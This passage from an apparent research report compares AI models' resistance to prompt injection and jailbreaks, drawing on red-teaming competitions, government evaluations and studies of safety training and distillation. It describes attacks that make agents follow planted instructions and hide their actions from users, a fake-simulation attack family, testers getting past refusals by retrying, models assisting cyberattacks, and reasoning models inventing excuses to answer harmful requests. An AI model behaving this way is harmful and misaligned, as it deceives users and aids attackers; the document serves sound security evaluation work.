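Gray Swan has also run public competitions in which people attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Attackers got every model to break its rules in every scenario.

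Participants could attack an agent directly in conversation, which resembles a jailbreak, or plant instructions in its data. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and planted ones 27.1%. For actions the agent was forbidden to take, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. An agent that refused a forbidden action when the user asked for it often took the same sort of action when the instruction came from a document.

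The first competition included no Chinese developers and few open-weight models, two of which were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. One reusable attack worked on each of these two in 33% of scenarios, compared with 58% for Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, Llama and OpenAI's closed o3-mini were among the models most vulnerable to attacks developed against other models.

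Dziemian and colleagues analysed the second competition in March 2026. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attackers had to plant instructions in data and, in nearly every scenario, also get the agent to hide its actions from the user. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

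The overall success rates of the two competitions, 12.7% and about 3.2%, aren't comparable, so the lower second rate doesn't by itself show progress. The first is a share of user sessions, which could contain several attempts, and the second is a share of attempts. Dividing the first competition's successes by its attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%. The second competition also set a harder goal, because it required concealment.

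In the second competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking was 4.8%. The Claude and GPT models had clearly lower rates than the rest, and capability explained little of the difference. The organisers had asked for providers' filters to be turned off, so filters can't explain these lower rates, though they might in CAISI's tests.

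After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two newcomers. These are the results for some of the open-weight and closed models:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open | 30% |
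| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | Open | 53% |

The open-weight models were among the less robust models tested. Attackers hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, but Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are private, weren't hard to hijack either.

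The fourth open-weight model was SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to ignore planted instructions. The replay sample included up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario. It contains 217 attacks against SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it can't process images. This is consistent with the earlier result from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated the same kind of training.

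These figures are better for sorting models into broad groups than for ranking them exactly. Participants chose which models to attack, though they saw only anonymous labels, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could also see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually can't.

### Why attacks transfer mostly in one direction

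An attack that beats a robust model will often beat weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. The 44 sampled attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues also found in the first competition that attacks on robust models transferred best.

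Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit something basic about how models follow instructions. For example, in one family of attacks, the agent was told it was inside a simulation and given a fake control panel. With minor changes, these attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Selection could produce the same pattern even if the models share no weakness. A robust model blocks weaker attacks, so those that succeed are stronger on average and should also work well on other models. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is. With only 44 attacks, each rate has a margin of error of up to 15 points.

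If robustness to hijacking were a single quantity, every attack that beat a strong model would also beat all the weaker ones. The results fit this pattern fairly well when one model is much more robust than the other. Some of the exceptions are probably due to chance, because a successful attack sometimes fails when repeated on the same model.

Models with closer results rank differently depending on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were easier in the replay. Most models were weakest when calling tools, whereas Opus 4.5 was weaker when operating a computer through its screen. In Reflection's tests, Beam and Muse Glimmer were level on MirrorDojo but 13 points apart on MirrorDyn. A common scale can therefore separate Opus 4.5 from Qwen3 VL but can't reliably rank the models in the middle.

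People choosing an open-weight model learn the most from attacks that have already beaten a robust model, and much less from attacks collected from weak ones. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that hijacked Qwen3 VL but none of the closed models in the competition. Those closed models would all probably look almost perfect if tested on these attacks, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants hijacked more often than any other.

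## Differences within and between countries

Neither the hijacking nor the jailbreak results consistently favour one country. Some Chinese models have resisted jailbreaks better than several American ones, although the poor results of DeepSeek's models, taken alone, suggest a national gap.

### The case for a national gap

The widest gap comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation. According to NIST, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the four American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated.

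*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These ranges probably describe a slightly different set of results, since 94% falls just outside the first, but they imply a gap of about the same size. Other attacks could produce a smaller gap, but errors by the judge are very unlikely to explain an 86-point gap.

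Only one of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights, and NIST's announcement doesn't give its rate separately. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), and that only if the other three refused everything. If Ticong's range covers each model separately, the rate for gpt-oss was at most 12%. Either way, gpt-oss resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did, so having open weights doesn't explain DeepSeek's result.

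DeepSeek's newer models have had similar problems. *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to an attack that was already publicly known for its predecessor.

DeepSeek also came last in Cisco's first test of the company, in early 2025, though not by much. SecurityWeek reported that an automated jailbreaking method succeeded on all 50 of the HarmBench requests it tried against DeepSeek R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1. Success rates against the other models, none of them Chinese, ranged from 36% to 96%, so the next weakest model resisted only two of the 50 requests.

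These results concern only DeepSeek. The best evidence of a wider gap is Reflection AI's test of harmful requests, because every model in it has open weights. The six Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, refused or redirected 46% to 76% of the requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Reflection's own Beam refused or redirected 81% to 89%.

But only about half of those requests came in adversarial conversations, so the result partly reflects which requests each model normally refuses, not only how well its refusals withstand attack. Reflection also competes with the Chinese developers, and its model ranked first.

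### Mixed results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even under whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. This result is harder to fit into a simple national pattern. Using the best of 30 jailbreaks is normally a harsher test than using one, so the method probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 did so much better than R1-0528 had ten months earlier. But Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on those jailbreaks.

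CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Robustness therefore differs among Chinese developers' models even when the same tester compares them.

GLM-5.2 did much worse when the prompts didn't state a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that asks a model to build the most powerful attack it can against a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, so CAISI didn't need a jailbreak.

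Security researchers do this kind of work too, to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, but an attacker can leave out the criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, with and without a jailbreak. It answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the assessment. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

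Some hackers apparently find GLM-5.2 easier to jailbreak than CAISI did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, who reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking. This evidence is anecdotal, but both accounts could be right, because a hacker can spread a request over a conversation, reword it innocently or use a jailbreak that isn't on CAISI's list.

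Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Its limited ability still kept it from succeeding most of the time. In one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

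UK AISI had a similar experience in its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

These findings show that several leading Chinese models will help with cyberattacks, but they do not show whether American open-weight models would refuse. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, and it compared them with closed models. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the closed American models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that the testers could measure their full capability. The assessment therefore has no American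 refusal rate to compare with Kimi K3's.

### Why country and openness are hard to separate

The GLM-5.2 assessment compares refusals across countries only between Chinese open-weight models without filters and closed American models with filters (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus). Because country and openness vary together, the results can't separate their effects.

Suppose an American model and a Chinese model would each answer 40% of a set of sensitive biology questions, but the American company runs a filter that blocks 90% of its model's answers. A tester would record 40% for the Chinese model and 4% for the American one, even though the models themselves behave the same.

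CAISI's set-up is useful to a company choosing between a closed American service and a Chinese model run on its own servers, but it is less useful for finding out whether American developers train their models to be more robust.

CAISI could probably answer that question fairly easily. For its capability tests, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off and trained refusals still in place. Sending the biology questions to those versions would show how much of the gap comes from the filters. Adding gpt-oss or Gemma 4 to the comparison would also help.

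Anthropic also has an interest in the results of its own comparison, because it makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The high rates for GLM-5.3 are still a reason not to assume that GLM-5.2's good results on malicious requests carry over to its successor.

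Closed models aren't always robust, as Cisco's results for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast showed. A comparison between a Chinese open-weight model and "American models" therefore depends on which American models the tester picks and on the filters those models use.

CAISI's mandate helps explain which models it compares. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess the state of international competition in AI, and the natural way to do that is to compare the best Chinese models with the best American ones, which are closed. The models named in CAISI's evaluation announcements on NIST's news page since September 2025 come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

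Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a similar reaction, that "PRC models are easier to subvert". Both claims go well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer.

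The politics aren't a good reason to dismiss CAISI's measurements. CAISI later published GLM-5.2's good results on malicious requests and hijacking alongside its bad ones, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models. The choice of reference models is a bigger concern. The one American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison, gpt-oss, is among the most robust in other tests. Meta's Llama 3.3 would have been a much weaker reference, since it did worse than DeepSeek v3.1 in Cisco's conversation tests.

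### The gap in Cisco's data

Cisco's 2025 study avoids the confounding, because all eight of its models have open weights and it used the same attacks on each. Seven of the models are American or Chinese. These are the multi-turn attack success rates that Chang and colleagues measured, grouped by country:

| Country | Rate for each model | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemma-3-1B 25.86%, gpt-oss-20b 39.66%, Phi-4 54.20%, Llama 3.3-70B 87.02% | 206.74 ÷ 4 = 51.7% |
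| China | GLM-4.5-Air 48.36%, DeepSeek v3.1 79.65%, Qwen3-32B 86.18% | 214.19 ÷ 3 = 71.4% |

On average, attacks succeeded 19.7 percentage points more often on the Chinese models than on the American ones. Success rates varied more within each country, spanning 61 points among the American models and 38 among the Chinese models.

A standard way to compare the two kinds of difference is to calculate how much of the total variation the country labels account for. The mean of all seven rates is 60.13%. Subtracting this from each rate, squaring the results and adding them up gives the total variation, about 3,550. The part that lies between the countries comes from replacing each model's rate with the mean for its country:

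4 × (51.69 − 60.13)² + 3 × (71.40 − 60.13)² ≈ 666

Country therefore accounts for 666 ÷ 3,550, or about 19% of the variation. The other 81% is between developers from the same country.

Even 19% overstates how much the country labels explain, because any division of seven models into two groups will account for some of the variation by chance. Randomly assigned labels would account for one-sixth of it on average, or about 17%, which is only slightly less than the real labels do.

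Another check is to count how often random labels would produce a gap this large. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven models to call Chinese. The gap is at least 19.7 points whenever the three chosen rates add up to 214.19 or more, which happens in seven cases:

| Three models labelled Chinese | Sum of rates | Gap between the group means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | 252.85 | 42.3 points |
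| Llama, Qwen, Phi-4 | 227.40 | 27.4 points |
| Llama, Qwen, GLM | 221.56 | 24.0 points |
| Llama, DeepSeek, Phi-4 | 220.87 | 23.6 points |
| Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi-4 | 220.03 | 23.1 points |
| Llama, DeepSeek, GLM | 215.03 | 20.2 points |
| Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM (the real grouping) | 214.19 | 19.7 points |

A gap at least this large in the same direction would therefore arise by chance in 7 of the 35 groupings, or 20% of the time. Another five groupings give a gap at least as large in the opposite direction, for a total of 12 in 35, or 34%.

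This is weak evidence for a national gap, and seven models are too few to show whether one exists. Even if all three Chinese models had done worse than all four American ones, that result would have had a 1 in 35 chance of occurring at random.

Removing a single model can also change the gap considerably. The gap would grow to 31.5 points without Llama 3.3 and shrink to 11.1 points without Gemma-3-1B, whose low rate may be partly due to its small size.

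On single prompts, there is almost no gap. The American mean is 11.2%, the Chinese mean is 12.7%, and country accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Any weakness that Chinese developers show as a group in Cisco's data is in long conversations.

Comparing the models in pairs may be more useful to someone choosing between two of them. The four American and three Chinese models form 12 pairs with one model from each country. The Chinese model was easier to attack in 8 of these pairs and the American model in 4. Someone who always chose the American model would therefore end up with the weaker one in a third of the pairs, compared with half on average by tossing a coin.

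### The gap reverses in aiXamine's data

aiXamine, the broader of the two comparisons, gives the opposite result. This calculation takes one leading model from each developer, using the jailbreak scores of Deniz and colleagues, where a higher score means more resistance:

| Country | Score for each model | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss-120b 91.9, Gemma4-31B 73.6, Phi-4 56.8, Llama4-17B-16E 56.4 | 278.7 ÷ 4 = 69.7 |
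| China | Qwen3.5-27B 99.5, DeepSeek-R1 51.8 | 151.3 ÷ 2 = 75.7 |

The Chinese mean is six points better than the American mean, but it isn't representative of either Chinese model. Qwen3.5 ranked first of the six models and DeepSeek-R1 ranked last, with all four American models in between. Of the eight possible pairs of one American and one Chinese model, the American model did better in four and the Chinese model in four.

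The same calculation as before gives a total variation of about 2,037, of which about 48, or about 2%, is between the countries. There are 15 ways to label two of the six models Chinese, and 6 of them give a Chinese lead at least as large as the real one.

The Chinese lead also depends on Qwen3.5-27B's score, which may be too high because of the limit on reply length. If its true score were below 87.6, the American mean would be higher than the Chinese mean, since (87.6 + 51.8) ÷ 2 = 69.7. Replacing Qwen3.5-27B with the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 62.8, would lower the Chinese mean to 57.3.

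DeepSeek's score of 51.8 is for R1, a January 2025 model that is no longer current. Deniz and colleagues tested R1 as a hosted service and the other five models on their own machines. They left providers' content filters on, so if DeepSeek was running any, the downloaded weights could do worse than 51.8, which would also reduce the Chinese lead.

### How far a country label helps

Mistral, the only European developer in Cisco's study, doesn't fit a simple contrast between China and everyone else. Attacks on its model in conversation succeeded 92.8% of the time, a higher rate than for any Chinese model. Grouping Mistral's model with the four American ones raises the non-Chinese mean from 51.7% to 59.9% and narrows the gap with the Chinese models from 19.7 points to 11.5. Under this grouping, whether a model is Chinese accounts for less than 6% of the variation in success rates.

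A European company that avoided Chinese models and chose Mistral Large-2 instead would have been using the model that was easiest to attack. The model's age may explain part of this result, and one developer can't represent Europe.

The Chinese and American averages also rest on very few companies. Cisco's study covers three Chinese developers, and the aiXamine comparison covers two, excluding Moonshot and Z.ai. If one developer changes how it trains its models, the national average changes a lot. Results from the same developer also vary over time. Google's large Gemma models varied by 25.6 points over three generations in aiXamine, more than four times the gap between the countries.

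Some evidence still supports the national pattern. DeepSeek's models have done badly in tests by CAISI, FAR.AI and Cisco, which used different methods, so buyers have good reason to be cautious about them. Reflection's test and CAISI's biology questions provide evidence of a broader gap, but it is stronger evidence of a difference in coverage (which requests a model refuses in the first place) than in resistance to attack.

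A model's resistance to attack depends more on its developer than on its country. In Cisco's test conversations, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air was closer to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b than to either of the other Chinese models, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was within a point of Meta's Llama 3.3. Someone who rejected all Chinese models because of DeepSeek's results would reject GLM-4.5-Air and might accept Llama 3.3, which was far easier to attack.

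Chang and colleagues explain their results by developers' priorities rather than nationality. They group Meta with Alibaba and Mistral as companies that put capability first and leave more of the safety work to whoever deploys the model, and contrast them with Google and OpenAI, which they credit with a stronger focus on safety. This grouping fits the results better than country does, partly because they proposed it after seeing the results. A fairer test is to look at what each developer did in training.

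## How safety training and distillation affect robustness

Training after pretraining can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In one experiment, training a small model on harmless reasoning problems raised the share of harmful requests it answered from under 5% to about 80%. Adding 50 safety examples to the training data kept the share at about 5%. It is harder to show that safety training explains the differences in robustness between developers' models, because some developers describe their methods in more detail than others and the best experiments didn't compare those methods directly.

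### The main methods of safety training

The simplest method, supervised training on example refusals, works well on openly harmful requests but teaches the model little about disguised ones. If every example sounds alarming, the model may also learn to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Preference training, which rewards the better of several of the model's own replies, can also discourage needless refusals and partial refusals, such as a warning followed by the forbidden instructions. The effect depends on which conversations the developer includes in training. For example, a model trained only on single messages may still comply with a harmful request on the tenth turn of a conversation.

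Developers can also train models on known jailbreaks. Training on HarmBench roughly halved attack success in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but adaptive attacks have broken several defences trained on example attacks.

A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. This is meant to help the model apply those rules to a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way, instead of judging the request by its resemblance to past examples.

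Reflection AI combined several of these methods for Beam. It trained one copy of the model for safety and general behaviour and another for coding and reasoning, then merged their abilities. It produced the reasoning examples for the safety copy in four steps:

1. A model received Reflection's safety policy along with a request, and wrote several candidate answers with its reasoning.
2. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
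3. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy.
4. The safety copy trained on the requests and the rewritten reasoning, without seeing the policy.

Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the supervised data for this copy. After each round of training, Reflection looked for prompts that still jailbroke the model and added them to the data. In some examples, the assistant had already given a harmful reply, and Reflection trained the model only on the final turn, where the assistant refused. This teaches a model to recover partway through a conversation, which is where many of the models in Cisco's test failed.

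Reflection then used reinforcement learning to reward the safety copy for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. This stage used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. In Reflection's own conversation test, it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%.

Merging the two copies partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. Overall, refusals rose by about 3.5% (1.083 × 0.956 ≈ 1.035) and answers fell by about 1.6% (0.895 × 1.099 ≈ 0.984). A developer's safety training can therefore have a large effect that a later stage mostly cancels.

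Even after this training, persistent attacks on Beam often succeeded. Gray Swan's Shade found a working attack in most scenarios about cyberattacks, influence operations and general harm, but in fewer than half of those about biological and chemical weapons.

### What developers document

Chang and colleagues compared their test results with what the eight developers had published about their models:

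| Developer | What Chang and colleagues found in the documents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Steps against malicious retraining, and jailbreak tests in which gpt-oss-20b refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time |
| Google | Steps against malicious retraining, and a description of "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma 3 |
| Meta | Steps against malicious retraining, and a statement that developers can tailor safety to their own use |
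| Microsoft | Steps against malicious retraining |
| Z.ai | Results on safety benchmarks for GLM-4.5, with "room for improvement" in some categories |
| Alibaba | No acknowledgement of safety or security in the technical report |
| DeepSeek | No acknowledgement of safety or security in the technical report |
| Mistral | No acknowledgement of safety or security, apart from a warning that the model has no moderation mechanisms |

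Little of this concerns jailbreaks. Defenses against malicious retraining are meant to stop people from changing the weights and may do nothing against someone who only writes prompts. OpenAI's refusal rates are more relevant, and Cisco's single-turn result for gpt-oss-20b roughly agrees with them. But attackers succeeded in about 40% of Cisco's multi-turn conversations with the model.

A developer may have done safety training without mentioning it in its report. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4 out of 100 on aiXamine's nine tests of harmful or offensive prompts, the same as Google's Gemma4-31B and just below gpt-oss-120b's 98.2. A filter on DeepSeek's hosted service may have raised that score, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B also withstood 87% of Cisco's single-prompt attacks. Both developers very probably trained their models to refuse, even if they didn't report it.

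Chang and colleagues did this reading in 2025, and several of the developers have since released new models. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google states that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, and that internal safety teams helped develop it. This is a stronger commitment than a general promise of safety. But an evaluation only finds weaknesses, and a buyer also needs to know what Google did about them in training. Reflection's account of Beam is more useful here because another developer could try to copy the method.

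### Whether developers' priorities explain the scores

Because Chang and colleagues sorted developers into capability-first and safety-focused groups after seeing the scores, the good fit is weak evidence.

A cruder test, which leaves less room for interpretation, compares models by whether their developers' technical reports acknowledged safety. According to Chang and colleagues, the reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. Multi-turn attacks succeeded an average of 86.2% of the time against those developers' models and 51.0% against the other five. Only three of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight models give an average of at least 86.2%, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

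That is suggestive, but Meta doesn't fit the pattern. It documented safety measures, yet attackers succeeded in 87% of conversations with its model. Chang and colleagues put Meta in the capability-first group because it had told developers they were "in the driver seat" on safety. Grouping Meta with the three developers that documented no safety measures puts the four weakest models in one group and the four strongest in the other. Randomly assigning the eight models to two groups of four would produce this split only 1 time in 70, but that figure means little when someone has chosen the grouping to fit the results.

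Results from newer models and other tests are a fairer check on the theory. If a developer's priorities are stable and determine robustness, Google's models should keep doing well, and Alibaba's and DeepSeek's should keep doing badly.

Google's record is uneven. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search that evolves varied attack prompts. The attack success rate rose from about 19% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% for Gemma 4. Both changes appeared in every repetition of the search, and aiXamine's scores for the large Gemma models moved in the same directions. Chang and colleagues cited Gemma 3, the weakest of the three generations, as an example of a safety-focused design.

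The study hypothesizes that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and did much better. Gemma 4's improvement was uneven across attack categories. Attacks seeking misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time, while success rates in four other categories were at or near zero.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had near-perfect scores on aiXamine's jailbreak tests, although the limit on reply length may have inflated them. DeepSeek's Flash model improved sharply between V4 and V4.1. In Reflection's conversation test, the share of harmful requests it refused or redirected rose from 24.4% to 59.9% for biological weapons and from 36.9% to 77.4% for cyberattacks.

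Reflection also tested agents against a simulated malicious user, who began with a legitimate task and then pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, adapting to each reply. A judge model rated the harm in each conversation from 1 to 10, and a median rating of 5 or more counted as compliance. Three Chinese developers each had an older and a newer model in the test:

| Developer | Older model | Harmful compliance | Newer model | Harmful compliance |
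|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 52.7% | V4.1 Flash | 4.4% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | Kimi K3 | 7.0% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | GLM-5.3 | 9.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max complied 12.8% of the time and Beam 14.5%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b complied 47.0% of the time. gpt-oss-120b is older than most of the other models here, and OpenAI may have trained it mainly to refuse in ordinary chat. Based on Cisco's grouping, though, one would still have expected it to do better than the DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

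A developer's reputation is therefore a poor guide to how robust its next model will be. Safety training could still be the main cause of the differences, because a developer can change its methods between releases. This would fit UK AISI's view that effort on safeguards matters more than capability. But DeepSeek may have changed other things between V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, so even comparing those two models doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

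### Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

Comparing models that share a base removes many of the other differences. Deniz and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. This is distillation, and here its purpose was to give a small model some of R1's reasoning ability. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Test area | Llama-3.1-8B | After distillation from R1 |
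|---|---|---|
| Classifying altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Classifying text in unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Harmful or offensive prompts | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The largest drop, from 56.9 to 2.6, was in accuracy on altered inputs, an older sense of robustness. Deniz and colleagues call this drop a "robustness collapse", but it does not mean that jailbreaks almost always succeeded. The jailbreak score fell by 11.5 points and the score for harmful or offensive prompts by 23.2, so distillation seems to have weakened ordinary refusals more than resistance to disguised requests.

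The test itself may have caused part of the collapse. The classification questions have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score roughly 33% to 50%. The distilled model scored 2.6, and it seems likelier that it often gave no usable answer than that the altered text fooled it nearly every time. It may have still been reasoning when it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, or it may not have given its answer in the expected form. The score of 10.0 on restyled text supports this explanation, since nobody chose those changes to mislead a model.

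For jailbreaks, the limit could instead make the distilled model look safer than it was, as it may have for Qwen3.5, so the true fall could be larger than 11.5 points.

If DeepSeek began with a version of Llama that Meta had only pretrained, the distilled model never received Meta's refusal training. Its lower scores would then be due to the lack of that training, not to distillation undoing it.

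### The proposed mechanism

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way the smaller model, or student, learned from its teacher. In off-policy distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. Training minimises

average of −log p_student(teacher's answer | prompt)

where p_student is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's exact answer. It is like learning to write by copying out someone else's essays.

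On-policy distillation is closer to having your own essays marked. The student writes an answer, and training compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. It then minimises

average of D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), over answers that the student wrote

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. This comparison requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. R1 and Llama divide text differently, so the distilled model's training did not include this correction.

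Without it, according to Deniz and colleagues, the student becomes overconfident about the teacher's exact wording. Its probabilities concentrate on very few continuations (low entropy), and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. This could happen if the student memorises a single answer to each prompt. But copying doesn't have to produce overconfidence, because a student that learns from many varied answers should come closer to the teacher's own spread of probabilities.

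To support their explanation, the researchers compared the models' internal activations on 50 altered prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between Llama and its R1-distilled version was 0.09. It was 0.83 between Llama and its Cogito version, whose distillation did include on-policy correction. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding figures were 0.07 and 0.53.

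R1 distillation therefore changed the models' internal workings far more, but the comparison doesn't measure how confident they became. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, just before the reply. At that point, the activations of a model about to start reasoning might be very different from those of a model about to give a label, even if both were equally robust.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. R1-Qwen3-8B, which was also distilled from R1, scored 65.6 on altered text and 59.4 on jailbreaks, both higher than the undistilled Llama-3.1-8B. Distillation from R1 doesn't always cause a collapse in robustness, and Deniz and colleagues don't explain why it didn't in this model.

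Beam shows that on-policy distillation can largely preserve refusals, since the merging stage lowered them by only 4.4%. But one of its two teachers had received dedicated safety training. A student may also learn weak refusals from a teacher such as R1, whose jailbreak score was just 51.8.

### How harmless reasoning training weakens refusals

Training on reasoning can weaken refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open-weight models that had been given extra training in subjects such as maths, science and code. They sent StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests undisguised. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning versions.

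The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained one useful detail. The researchers also fixed the length of the reasoning at 500 tokens, and a model given more tokens might behave differently. Neither choice is likely to explain a gap of more than 50 points, because the same scoring found very few harmful answers from the original models.

In many cases, the reasoning model generated an excuse for answering a harmful request. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model first described the problem, then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model generates the kind of excuse that an attacker would normally have to write. It occurred in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending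 on the model, so it explains only some of them.

The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% unsafe.

To check whether the excuses themselves mattered, the researchers examined one of the models, s1.1-7B, and identified activation patterns linked to complying and to judging a request harmful. Across 102 examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, both measures barely changed. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

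Off-policy distillation does not fully explain the weak refusals in these results. One of the nine models, UniReason, had the same problem even though it was trained only with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

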